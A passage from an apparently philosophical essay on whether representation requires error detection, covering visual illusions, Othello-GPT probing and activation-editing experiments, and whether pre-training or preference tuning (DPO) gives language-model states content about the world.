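so agreement is strong evidence that both are right. But if every fault comes from a shared power supply that slows both indicators equally, they are wrong together in 1 hour out of 100 and agree perfectly. The controller then finds no inconsistency and detects no error. *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?* (2020), a commentary on Bielecka's book, considers apparent counterexamples to the idea that coherence is a guide to truth. It concludes that they don't undermine coherence as a basis for a system's "epistemic hygiene". That seems reasonable, since a practice can reduce errors without catching all of them.

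A coherence check works only if the readings are already about something. The readings 60 and 50 conflict only because both are about the speed of the same engine at the same time. If the second instrument were a temperature gauge, there would be no conflict. Detection therefore can't be the original source of content. Bielecka and Miłkowski can accept this, because they start from a teleosemantic view on which functions supply content. Detection might still be necessary for content, since a system might have to acquire content and the ability to check it together.

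*Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* (2020) argues that error detection gives truth a causal role. If a mechanism contains an error detector, or interacts with one, whether its representations are true affects what happens. This would answer the worry that only the vehicle has effects, as with the fuel gauge's needle. The gain is real but limited. The controller reacts to a disagreement between two readings, so two false readings that agree don't have this effect. Truth can also matter without a detector. The basic car crashes because its groove doesn't match the track, and a matching groove would prevent the crash.

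### Alice waits for a bus

Bielecka and Miłkowski also argue from rational action. Alice wants to get to her university. She remembers that a direct bus usually leaves from a certain stop at 9:05, so she waits there, not knowing that the company cancelled the service the day before. Waiting won't get her to the university, so either she is irrational or she is wrong about her situation. Nothing else suggests she is irrational, so she must be wrong. A dog that digs for a bone its owner has already removed is in the same position.

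They extend this to learning, including unconscious learning. In experiments with masked signals, participants learn to hold back certain actions even though they don't consciously notice the signals. They argue that if a process in the brain improves by learning from its mistakes, some state in that process must have been mistaken.

This is a good argument that learning from mistakes requires misrepresentation, but it doesn't show that misrepresentation requires the ability to learn from mistakes. Alice's belief is already false at 9:04, before anything has gone wrong from her point of view. She can find out that it is false, and the two philosophers suggest that sensitivity to accuracy separates misrepresentation from mere malfunction. But the explanation of why she is standing at the stop doesn't use that capacity, since it would be the same if she never learned about the cancellation.

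By 9:30 Alice knows that something is wrong, but not what. Her plan depended on at least four assumptions: that the bus still runs, that it stops here, that it comes at about 9:05, and that her watch is right. The plan's failure shows only that they aren't all true, which rules out one of the $2^4 = 16$ combinations of true and false. To find out which are false, she has to ask someone or check another clock, and each of these tests depends on further assumptions.

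Bickhard allows for this, since he says only that a failed action shows at least one of its presuppositions to be false. On his account, the expectation as a whole, that waiting here leads to the university, turned out to be false. But then the failure alone gives us no reason to say that Alice had a separate belief about the timetable. A person can usually find the mistake by running further tests, but a simple system that can only register that an action has failed can't do this.

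Action can also succeed when a representation is false, like the thirsty monkey that happened to find a pool on the way to a dried-up stream, or fail when a representation is true. Suppose that Gładziejewski's car sometimes slips on a patch of oil:

| | The car gets through | The car hits the sides |
|---|---|---|
| The groove matches the track | It keeps a good map | The slip caused the collisions, so it discards a good map |
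| The groove doesn't match | The slip cancelled out the error, so it keeps a bad map | It discards a bad map |

A detector of failed actions evaluates the map correctly only when there is no slip. That may be good enough for a car that has to finish a race. But detecting a failed action differs from detecting a false representation, and an argument for the first doesn't automatically support the second.

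### Where correction would lead

Buckner's (2022) theory uses error detection to answer a different question: what content a state has. Most of the accounts described earlier base content on the past or on present causal links, but Buckner's is forward-looking. On his theory, a state is about whatever learning from errors would make it indicate more reliably.

This gives a simple answer in the case of the woman at the gate. Her HORSE state fires at a cow in the dark, so she expects the animal to whinny when she calls it, but it moos. If she learned from such surprises, HORSE would gradually stop responding to cows and still respond to horses. HORSE therefore already means "horse", and firing at the cow was a mistake. Fodor's objection about a cow that might have wandered past on the last evening of her training doesn't undermine this answer, which depends on how she would have reacted to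 finding out that the animal was a cow.

The theory also has an advantage with the trained rat, because later correction can distinguish between contents that past rewards fitted equally well: the light, the switch and the availability of food. Suppose the light now comes on when no food is available. If the rat soon stopped pressing at the light alone but still pressed whenever some other sign of food appeared, that would favour "food available" over "light on". Bielecka and Miłkowski report Buckner's related view that sensitivity to error is evidence for giving such states determinate contents.

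It is hard to distinguish correction from a change in meaning. If the farm sells its horses and buys donkeys, which also give rides, the child who used to run to the gate for a horse ride will soon run there for a donkey ride. Her state may always have meant "animal that gives rides", or it may have meant "horse" and then acquired a new meaning. On Buckner's theory, the state's future development is supposed to reveal its present content, but here we would have to know the present content to tell which developments count as corrections.

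A defender can appeal to what the child expected at the time. If she expected a whinny as well as a ride, a braying donkey would surprise her, and the surprise would count against calling the donkey a horse. This reply seems sensible, but it makes the content of HORSE depend on the contents of her expectations. Unless those get their content from somewhere else, the same question arises about them.

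The theory is also of little help with states that experience doesn't change. If no number of pellets alters the frog's reflex, correction wouldn't move it in any direction. Either SNAP has no content, or it gets its content from something other than correction, such as its evolutionary history.

### Two lines that go on looking unequal

The frog is a poor test case for the requirement, because defenders of the requirement can simply deny that SNAP is a representation. It is harder for them to deny that human vision involves representations. In *Error detection is not necessary for representation*, Hacohen and Aizawa (2026) discuss the condition that a state is a representation for a system only if the system can detect errors in the state's occurrences. They argue that the condition is unmotivated and too strong, since theories committed to it can't accommodate the representations that researchers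 have proposed to explain visual illusions.

In the familiar Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines are equally long. One has arrowheads at its ends, with short fins that fold back towards the middle. The other has fins that point outwards, and it looks longer. A natural explanation is that the observer's visual system produces a state that falsely represents this line as longer.

The condition has a serious problem if the system it refers to is her visual system. If she measures the lines, she learns that they are equal, but the false visual state persists. As far as anyone can tell from the illusion, nothing in her visual system detects the mistake. The condition would then imply that the state isn't a representation, so it couldn't explain the illusion by misrepresenting the lines.

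The obvious reply is that the relevant system is the whole person, who detects the error with a ruler. Zavagno (2023), in *Illusion as a Cognitive Clash Rooted in Perception*, makes such a comparison part of experiencing an illusion, because people notice an illusion only when what they see clashes with what they know. This reply satisfies the condition as literally stated, and it fits the idea that the visual state belongs to the person and helps to guide what she does.

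But the person-level version of the condition makes content depend on abilities that have nothing to do with how the state arises or what it does. Imagine a bird whose visual system works the same way as the woman's. It picks whichever of two worms looks longer, but has no means of comparing their lengths more accurately. The same explanation would cover the bird's choice and the woman's first impression, yet her visual state would have content and the bird's would not, just because she can use a ruler. It would be odd if a vision scientist had to find out whether she can use one before saying what her visual state represents.

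The reply also needs a limit on how large the system can be. A driver can discover that her fuel gauge is stuck, so driver and gauge together form a system that detects the error. Nobody would conclude that this makes the needle's content underived. A defender will say that a person's visual system is part of her in a way that a gauge isn't, which is surely true. But then whether content is underived depends largely on being part of the right kind of system, and less on detecting errors.

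Even if the woman's measurement counts as detection, it doesn't repair the visual state. She corrects her belief and stops trusting her eyes about lines with fins, as Macbeth stopped believing in the dagger while still seeing it. Bielecka and Miłkowski acknowledge this kind of case, and say that their argument concerns errors one can easily recover from, whereas one can't normally stop seeing a stick in water as bent. That limit is fair, but it leaves a large class of apparent misrepresentations for which they haven't shown that correction is needed.

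Bickhard might hope that action would expose the error without a ruler. If the line were a rod and the woman reached for its ends, she might open her hand too wide. But some researchers think the brain processes vision separately for perception and for guiding movement, and experiments seemed to show that illusions affect action less than perception. If so, her hand could be accurate while her perception was wrong, and the action wouldn't fail. Henke (2024) reports in *Reexamining the Psychophysical Evidence for the Two Visual Streams* that critics have challenged this evidence. Even if the critics are right, her fingers would still close on the rod, so a small error in her grip needn't make the action fail.

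Checking for coherence within vision may not help either. Smeets and Brenner (2023) propose that researchers should suppose that people answer separate questions about the world as they arise, rather than maintain one coherent representation of it. On this view, someone might correctly judge where each end of a line is and still misjudge its length. If nothing compares the two answers, the inconsistency goes unnoticed.

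A more radical way to defend the condition is to deny that the visual state is in error. According to naïve realists, illusions never involve perceptual error. Byrne and Green (2025), in *Whither Naïve Realism?*, criticise attempts to defend this claim and favour representationalism. Some opponents of mental representation also regard the notion of a perceptual illusion as biased towards representations, though *The Radical Enactivist and Ecological Enterprise of Getting Rid of (or Taming) Perceptual Illusions* (2025) casts doubt on this. If the mistake lies only in the judgement that one line is longer, the woman can detect and correct it. But after she measures the lines and drops that judgement, one line still looks longer to her, and that needs explaining. This defence also isn't available to someone like Gładziejewski, who wants error detection to explain how internal representations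 work.

Other errors are hard to correct because of the kind of representation a system uses. In *More about Error*, Cummins calls an error "forced" if the system's way of representing things lacks the means to avoid it. For example, a navigator who can record places only on a flat chart will always get some distances wrong, however often she redraws it, because no flat chart preserves all the distances on a globe. She may well notice that voyages take longer than the chart implies, but the chart would contain the same errors if she never sailed far enough to notice.

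### What Macbeth's empty hand shows

These cases count against the claim that a system must be able to detect its errors for its states to have content. Bickhard's argument shows that learning requires some access to one's failures, but not that having content does. Gładziejewski's car can follow a wrong map without any sensors, and the person-level reply to illusions makes the content of a visual state depend on facts about the rest of the person that seem irrelevant to it. Reserving the word "representation" for systems that monitor themselves would mark a real difference between people and frogs, but it wouldn't show that a frog's states can't be false.

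The claim that correction determines which content a state has is only partly right. When a system can learn, the direction of its corrections can narrow down what its states are about, as with the rat and the light. But this works only if the system has expectations that already have content, and it doesn't apply to states that learning can't change.

Error detection is most useful as evidence of what a system represents. When Macbeth's hand closes on nothing, he concludes that there was no dagger. If he had believed only that something looked like a dagger, the empty hand wouldn't have counted against his belief. His reaction therefore supports the interpretation that he believed there was a dagger. The frog gives us no such evidence when it swallows a pellet and snaps at the next one, so we have to work out what SNAP represents, if anything, from how it arose and what it does.

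## A network trained only on game transcripts: Othello-GPT

Nothing corrects a frog that snaps at a pellet, whereas pre-training corrects a neural network on every prediction it makes. If content required only a lot of correction, any pre-trained network would have it. But the corrections come from a record, and it isn't obvious that they can make the network's states represent anything outside that record. Researchers have studied this question with a network trained only on lists of moves from Othello games. They can compare its internal states with the position on the board, which is much easier than comparing a chatbot's states with the world.

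### What the loss measures

The pre-training penalty, usually called the loss, is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the network gave to the actual next item. The loss is 1.61 at a probability of 0.2 and 0.22 at 0.8. The network computes these probabilities from scores, one for each possible item. The loss falls fastest if training raises the actual item's score in proportion to $1 - P$ and lowers every other score in proportion to that item's own probability. The increase is therefore four times as large at a probability of 0.2 as at 0.8. Because each change is proportional to the difference between the prediction and the record, "error correction" is a fair name for the process.

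Kazakhstan renamed its capital from Astana to Nur-Sultan in 2019 and changed it back in 2022. Suppose the training text contains a page from 2021 that gives the capital as Nur-Sultan, and treat each name as a single item. A network that gives "Nur-Sultan" a probability of 0.2 at this point has a loss of 1.61, and training reduces the loss by making the outdated name more probable. If 3 pages in 10 have the old name and nothing else distinguishes them, the lowest average loss comes from giving it a probability of 0.3:

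$$-0.3\ln 0.3 - 0.7\ln 0.7 \approx 0.61.$$

Raising the probability that a network gives the current, correct name to 0.99 would more than double its average loss, to about 1.39.

The training program, not the network, computes the loss. If we count the two as one system, it detects errors and corrects how it produces predictions, which natural selection never did for the frog. But these errors are mismatches between probabilities and tokens. The loss is large when a page truthfully reports something surprising, and almost zero when a page repeats a common falsehood.

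### Twenty million games and no board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on records of Othello games. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs, black on one side and white on the other, on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the player then turns the trapped discs over. The game starts with four discs on the board, which leaves 60 squares to play.

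A transcript is a list of squares, such as F5, D6, C3. It doesn't include colours or which discs turned over, and a disc can change colour several times after a player places it. The network received each square as one of 60 arbitrary tokens, with no indication that C4 is next to B4. It had eight layers and began with random weights.

Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games that a program had generated from random legal moves, and another on expert games from a collection of about 140,000. Neither version received the rules or a picture of the board. The game records contained no illegal moves, and the training didn't label moves as legal or illegal.

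Because the generated moves were random, even a perfect network couldn't have predicted them. If a position has 10 equally likely legal moves, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of 0.1, and the loss is 2.30 whichever one comes next, so a high loss on a particular move doesn't show that the network made a mistake about the game. Training could favour legal moves only because predictions that gave probability to illegal moves had a higher average loss over many games.

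The researchers then tested whether each network's most probable move was legal in new games. The move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the network trained on random games and 5.17 per cent of the time for the one trained on expert games, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they trained another network without any games that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. In games that did open with C5, this network's most probable move was illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time.

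### Reading the board off the activations

The legal moves depend on the position and colour of the discs, so Li and colleagues looked for this information inside the network. They trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activations alone. A probe that always guessed "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. The table gives the lowest error rate in any layer for linear probes, which can only weight and add the activations, and for slightly more complex nonlinear probes.

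| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on expert games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A low error rate doesn't by itself show that the network computes the board state. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a powerful probe might recover the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules during its own training, and compute the board state itself. This is less likely because the nonlinear probe does hardly better than the linear one on the untrained network's activations, which also preserve some information about the moves. Still, the trained network might store the moves in a form that makes it easier for the probe to compute the board state.

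The more important evidence comes from changing the activations. Li and colleagues chose a square in a partial game and altered the activations until the probe classified that square as having a different state. They began in a middle layer and repeated the change in every later one. They then compared the legal moves on the altered board with an equal number of the network's most probable moves, counting every missing legal move and every illegal one as an error. Over 1,000 cases, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for its unedited predictions scored against the same altered boards. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the altered board, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

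Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Let $c$ be $+1$ for a black disc and $-1$ for a white one, and let $s$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. The network encodes $cs$. To recover the colour, a probe has to multiply by $s$ again, since $c = (cs)s$, and a linear probe can't multiply two of its inputs. Using the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" raised the accuracy of linear probes from at most 75.0 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

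This made the edits much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector to the activations in each layer, pushing them in the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction for one square. After they changed a disc's owner, the predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. After they erased a disc, the figures were 0.02 and 2.73. They also found a direction for the discs that had just turned over, a feature nobody had looked for in the original experiments.

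### What Harding's tests establish

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three tests for whether a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use this information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

Othello-GPT passes the first test because the probes can recover the board, and the second because the edits change the predicted moves in the right way. If the network had stored the board without using it, the edits would have changed the probes' output but not the predicted moves.

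For the third test, suppose the researchers change the network's representation of D3 from "yours" to "mine" when the disc belongs to the opponent. The network then predicts moves that would be legal if the disc were the player's own, some of which are illegal in the actual game. Misrepresentation explains this failure well, but the researchers caused it. It would be more convincing to find that one of the rare illegal moves the network predicts without intervention happened because it represented a square wrongly.

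*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions much like Harding's first two but leaves out the third. It argues that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain success and failure, so criteria for detecting representations needn't include a capacity for misrepresentation. This argument concerns which evidence a researcher should look for, and it leaves open whether a representation must be capable of being false. The paper also objects that Harding's tests make representation relative to a chosen task.

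The probes' mistakes are harder to interpret. *Use and usability* (2026) describes a view on which information is usable only if it is in a certain format, such as one that a linear decoder can read. On this view, the mistakes of the best such decoder may count as misrepresentations, so the network might misrepresent the 0.4 per cent of squares that the "mine" and "yours" probe gets wrong. But by the same reasoning, a researcher who knew only about the black and white labels would have concluded that the network misrepresented about a quarter of the board, even though nearly all its moves were legal. The format has to be one that the network itself uses, and only the edits can show that it does.

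In one case that Li and colleagues illustrate, the network seems to repair an error. They changed a disc's colour in the fifth layer, but the probe decoded the original colour from the sixth. They had to repeat the edit in later layers before the change lasted. This is probably because later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which they had not edited. So the sixth layer may have recomputed the colour from the rest of the game without the network detecting an error in the fifth.

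### The board and the shortcuts

Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the network often has all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the complete board. This starts at about the thirtieth move and becomes more common as the game goes on. It suggests that the network doesn't always work out the board first and the legal moves second.

Nanda and colleagues suggest that Othello-GPT may use simpler rules near the end of a game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. This is clearest if a game reaches the sixtieth move, when the only possible move is the one square that the transcript hasn't mentioned. The network can find it by eliminating the other 59, without knowing the discs' colours. But when they edited the network's internal board in 1,000 late positions, its predictions still followed the altered board, with an average of 0.112 errors. The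 network therefore seems to use both shortcuts and the board.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99 per cent accuracy in what they call unsupervised grounding, and that the models learned very similar features. The internal board is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one network. The result is weaker evidence against shortcuts, because all seven models could encode the board and still bypass it when something simpler works.

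A network trained in this way needs to encode only the distinctions that affect the next move or later ones. In the middle of a game, nearly every disc might affect some later move, so the network needs to encode practically the whole board. Near the end, many discs can no longer affect any move, and the network could lose track of them without increasing its loss.

### Selected for carrying information about the board

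Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which appeared in a journal in 2026, go further than Harding. They ask what would make a network's internal states mean something independently of human interpreters, and draw two conditions from teleosemantic theories:

1. The states must carry information about something in the world because of a causal connection with it.
2. A process of selection must have given them the function of carrying this information, which the system then uses.

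They think the first condition is fairly easy to meet, because the connection can run through the people who wrote the training text, just as someone can learn a name from others without having met the person it names.

The second condition is harder to meet, since pre-training selects only for predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this prediction the model's proximate function, and distinguish it from the ultimate functions that a model may acquire by predicting tokens. They argue that human ratings can establish functions that involve the world. More tentatively, they argue that pre-training can also do this without ratings in limited domains.

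Their argument from pre-training depends on compression. There are many ways to describe each state of the world. Suppose a text gives the capitals of 200 countries, each in the same 50 phrasings. A network could memorise all 10,000 sentences, or store 200 pairs of countries and capitals and 50 phrasings, 250 items in all. The second method needs far fewer resources, and its advantage grows with the number of phrasings. So training should favour internal states that track the underlying facts.

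Coelho Mollo and Millière support this with a mathematical result. An efficient code needs $-\log_2 P$ bits for an item with probability $P$, which is the loss in different units. A next word with a probability of 0.2 takes 2.32 bits to encode, and one with a probability of 0.8 takes 0.32. Reducing the loss on a text is therefore the same as encoding it in fewer bits. They add that when a structured domain has produced the text, the most efficient encoding breaks it down by the causes that produced it.

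However, the equivalence covers only part of the argument. The loss counts the bits needed to encode the text with the network's help, but not the size of the network, so it would not penalise a large enough network for memorising every sentence. The limited number of weights, or a tendency of training to find compact solutions, favours the 250 items over the 10,000 sentences. Othello-GPT did face such a limit, since a network of its dimensions has roughly 25 million weights, while 20 million games contain up to 1.2 billion moves. Many orders of moves also lead to the same position, so working out the position saves a great deal of the network's capacity.

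Coelho Mollo and Millière use Othello-GPT as their main example. On their account, the network's internal states came to encode the board because doing so helped it predict moves. The function of those states is therefore to carry information about the board, and they are accurate if the board is as they encode it. Tracking the board helps lower the network's loss, just as the heart's pumping helps an animal survive.

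A text has causes other than its subject matter. A network best predicts whether a page will say "Astana" or "Nur-Sultan" by tracking both the history of the name and the date of the page. Even an outdated sentence favours an internal state that tracks facts about the world, because the name did change. But if a page repeats a rumour, its wording depends on what the writer believed, and a state that tracks the belief predicts the wording just as well as one that tracks the facts. Compression favours states that track whichever causes help with prediction, whether or not the text is about them.

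The two philosophers also suggest that a prompt can set a further task. If it gives several colour words with their numerical codes, a model may work out the codes for other colours, and the correct codes depend on the colours. They propose that the model's processing then selects activations that suit the task, although its weights stay fixed. This is a looser sense of selection than the one that gives hearts their function, since success doesn't make the activations persist unless something later preserves them.

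### A likeness that the network has to exploit

On Shea's account, content can be based on a structural match, which is a mapping that preserves relations. If two internal states are close to each other, for example, the places they correspond to are also close. In the rat's hippocampus, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to have strong excitatory connections to each other. According to several models, the brain uses these connections to work out a short route before the rat sets off.

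In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) applies this idea to networks trained on text. Structural matches are easy to find. Distances between points in a space of neural activity might, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy. A match supports a representation only if the system exploits it, which means that the system's processing is sensitive to the internal relation and its success at its tasks depends on how well that relation matches the outside structure.

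Williams finds some evidence of the required sensitivity. In one study, researchers extracted a vector that changed a language model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the model would otherwise have answered "China", adding the same vector made it answer "Beijing". The method was unreliable and had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, but the result suggests that the relation between the vectors for a country and its capital can affect the model's answer.

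The second requirement leads to Williams's main problem, which is that a text-bound system has only text as input and output, so it isn't clear that it has any tasks in the world at which to succeed. He imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but for a while most people don't hear about it and go on writing "Warsaw". A model that answers "Warsaw" then fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to give the most probable next word. Following Shea, Williams uses a model's training history to determine which task it has, and he concludes that the task of a model with only pre-training is to produce probable words.

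This doesn't immediately rule out content about the world. A model might use the actual relations between countries and capitals as an intermediate step. If a prompt seemed to come from someone who knew little geography, the model could start with the right capital and then adjust its answer towards a likely mistake. But another model might skip this step and rely only on which names people tend to write together.

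Williams proposes altering a model's activations in two ways to find out which kind it is. One alteration would make them match the real relations more closely, so that "Nigeria" goes with "Abuja". The other would make them match the patterns in the text more closely, where "Nigeria" may go more often with "Lagos". The model exploits whichever match contributes more to its success. For a pre-trained model, success has to mean more probable words, even when they are false. Williams discusses one experiment in which shifting a model's activations away from a city's correct coordinates made its answers about countries worse. He points out that the experiment measured whether the answers were true instead of how probable they were, and didn't compare the effect with that of disturbing the patterns in the text.

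Othello-GPT meets some of these requirements, but it may not meet all of them. Li and colleagues found a structural match: their probes' vectors for the 64 squares formed a pattern somewhat like the board's grid. But the edits changed the state of one square at a time and left the relations between squares alone. The edits therefore show that the network uses the information about each disc, but they don't show that it uses the resemblance to the grid.

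### Is it only co-occurrence?

On a rival view, the internal states of pre-trained models are about text. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* uses the selection history that teleosemantics requires to argue that these states represent co-occurrence statistics. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, doubts that teleosemantics explains much about systems selected for linguistic adequacy.

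Whether Othello-GPT fits this verdict depends on what counts as a co-occurrence statistic. If the term means how often certain moves have followed others, the verdict looks wrong. The network trained without C5 openings predicted legal moves in games that began with C5. The edits to unreachable boards are even stronger evidence. No transcript leads to such a board, so there are no statistics about which moves usually follow it, yet the network's predictions fitted these boards very well.

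A defender could use "co-occurrence statistic" more broadly, to mean any feature that can be computed from a sequence and helps to predict the next item. The colour of the disc on D3 would then count as one. But calling it a statistic would no longer give us a reason to deny that the network's states are about the board, since the same feature would be both a statistic of the sequence and a fact about the board.

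The defender has a better argument, similar to the one about the frog. In training, "the disc on D3 is mine" and "the moves so far are of the kind after which these moves can follow" were true together. Training rewarded states that correlated with both, just as frogs got food when they struck at small dark moving things. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account favours the description about the board because the board position explains why those moves can follow. That seems the more natural explanation, but the loss would have been the same under either description.

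### A board that the transcript fixes

Othello is a poor case for telling the two descriptions apart because the moves and the rules together determine the entire board position. The image classifier had less to go on, since a photograph taken in the dark can leave open whether the animal is a horse or a cow. If one of Othello-GPT's states occurred only after transcripts that put the player's own disc on D3, it would carry the information that the disc is there, even by Dretske's strict definition. A text about a country rarely determines the facts about that country in this way.

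The random games also had no physical board. A program generated the moves, and the "world" that Othello-GPT tracks is an abstract position determined entirely by the rules and the list of moves. If a person plays blindfold while someone calls out the moves, and her opponent secretly turns over a disc, her idea of the board becomes false even though she has followed every move correctly. Nothing similar could happen to Othello-GPT during its training on random games. It could be wrong about a position only by working it out incorrectly from the moves.

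Games that people play at a table would be a fairer test, especially if the scribe sometimes made mistakes. Suppose a player puts a disc on D3 and the scribe writes C3. The later moves still come from the real board, so some of them will be illegal on the board that the transcript implies. With enough such games, a network could reduce its loss by inferring that the scribe had probably made a mistake and revising its internal board. Its states would then track the discs on the table where the transcript was wrong. Pre-training would have selected them for this, although the network had received only transcripts. Writing about the world is more like these games than the random ones, because writers make mistakes but the facts still affect what other people write.

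Even the scribe's games couldn't reproduce the case of the outdated capital. Suppose a network's training text ends in 2021, and a user asks it today for the capital of Kazakhstan. If the state behind its answer is about the city's current name, it became false when the city was renamed in 2022, even though the network didn't change. If the state is about what people wrote before the end of 2021, it is still accurate. Experiments with finished Othello games can't show which interpretation is right, because a given list of moves leads to the same position in every year.

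## A chatbot tuned on human ratings

Pre-training gives a network no signal from the world about the current name of Kazakhstan's capital. A person who knows the name can provide that signal during preference tuning by choosing between the network's answers. If a rater prefers "Astana" because the city is called Astana, the city's name has affected the network through her judgement. Whether this gives the network's states content about the city depends on what the ratings reward.

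### What one comparison changes

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the two steps developers originally used to tune a chatbot on human ratings. First, workers rank several answers to each prompt by norms such as honesty and harmlessness, and a second network learns to predict their rankings. Then reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that the second network gives its answers higher scores.

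Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers can leave out the second network and train the language model on the comparisons themselves. The loss for one comparison is

$$L = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

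- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, and $y_l$ is the one she rejected.
- $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to a whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the network, from before this stage, gives to the same answer.
- $\beta$ is a positive number, often 0.1. A smaller value lets the network move further away from the frozen copy.
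- $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, and the rater prefers an answer that names Canberra to one that names Sydney. At the start, the network and its frozen copy are identical, so both fractions are 1 and their logarithms are 0. Then $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ and the loss is 0.69. The update raises the probability of the Canberra answer and lowers that of the Sydney answer, with a strength proportional to $\beta(1 - \sigma)$.

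Suppose that after many updates the odds of the Canberra answer against the Sydney answer are 1,024 times what they were. Since $0.1 \times \ln 1{,}024 = \ln 2$, $\sigma$ is now 2/3, the loss is 0.41, and the push is two thirds as strong as at the start. If each answer is 50 tokens long, a change of only about 7 per cent in the probability of each token is enough to multiply the odds by 1,024.

Rafailov and colleagues derived the formula from a standard model of choice, in which $\sigma$ is the probability that a rater prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The loss therefore has the same form as in pre-training, $-\ln P$, but the network is now in effect predicting a rater's choice instead of the next token. Which city is actually Australia's capital affects the result only through that choice. If the rater thinks the capital is Sydney, the two answers swap places in the formula, and the same arithmetic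 makes "Sydney" more probable.

### The argument from post-training

Coelho Mollo and Millière require that a state carry information about something and that a process of selection gave it the function of doing so. Their main argument is that tuning on ratings meets the second condition much more directly than pre-training does:

1. Developers ask raters to reward factual accuracy, among other things.
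2. Whether an answer is accurate depends on how the world is.
3. Some internal states help the network to give accurate answers because they carry information about the world.
4. Tuning preserves these states, or strengthens their influence on the output, because they do this.
5. So these states have the function of carrying that information, and they misrepresent when they don't fit the world.

The fourth step resembles Dretske's account of the rat at the bar, in which reward gives an existing indicator a new role. A pre-trained network might already have one state that depends on which city is the capital of Australia, and another that depends on which city people mention most often. If raters keep choosing "Canberra", tuning could give the first state more influence and the second less.

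The argument requires that accuracy itself, and not something that usually goes with it, explains why the states persisted. The tuned network doesn't have to be accurate, just as the monkeys' "eagle" call didn't have to be right most of the time. The network also doesn't have to detect its own mistakes, since the raters do that during tuning.

### Nine hundred facts and a thousand beliefs

A rater can reward an answer for being true only if she believes it is true. According to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, the selection history that the argument relies on instead supports the conclusion that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs.

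Suppose that raters make 1,000 comparisons between a true answer and a false one, always choose the answer they believe, and are right 900 times. A network whose choices depended only on a state that tracked the facts would match 900 of the raters' choices, while one whose choices depended on a state that tracked the raters' beliefs would match all 1,000. The first network's lowest possible average loss would be 0.33, which it would reach by giving the true answer a $\sigma$ of 0.9 each time. The second could bring its loss close to 0.

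This is a bigger problem for the argument than the frog's case was for teleosemantics. Flies and small dark moving things occurred together in the pond, so the frog's history didn't settle which of them its state was about. When the small dark moving thing is not a fly but a lead pellet, the frog gets no meal, which is a reason to say its state is about food. When raters compare answers and believe something false, the network is still rewarded for matching their belief. By the reasoning Millikan applies to the frog, the network's state should then be about what raters believe.

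Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that raters' beliefs are worth matching only because they mostly track the facts. Raters believe that Canberra is Australia's capital because it is, and developers employ these people because they know such things. The belief would then just be a link between the network and the city, like the light between the fly and the frog's eye.

This reply is partly right, but the comparison with light is misleading. Neander held that selection favoured responding to the light because it was a means of responding to the object. In tuning, responding to the facts seems to be a means of matching the rater's belief, which earns the reward. The monkeys' alarm calls don't help either, because only the true alarms saved monkeys, whereas the 100 mistaken ratings shape the network as much as any other 100.

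The example also assumes that a network can predict the raters' mistakes. Some mistakes are shared and predictable, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Others are slips, such as a tired rater clicking on the wrong answer. No state of the network can track slips. The table shows how often, on average, each kind of state would match the raters, depending on what caused their 100 mistakes.

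| Cause of the 100 mistakes | State that tracks the facts | State that tracks shared beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| All shared misconceptions | 900 | 1,000 |
| 60 shared misconceptions, 40 slips | 900 | 960 |
| All slips | 900 | 900 |

In the last row, tracking raters' beliefs has no advantage because the facts explain everything about the ratings that a network could learn, so the reply looks much stronger. In the first row, the network can do better by learning which misconceptions people share. The strength of the objection therefore depends partly on whether raters' mistakes follow patterns that training can pick up, which is an empirical question.

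Even in the first row, the network might track raters' beliefs by working out the true answer and then adjusting it whenever there is a popular misconception. The state behind the first step would carry information about Australia, and that could be its function, even though the final output would be meant to match what raters believe.

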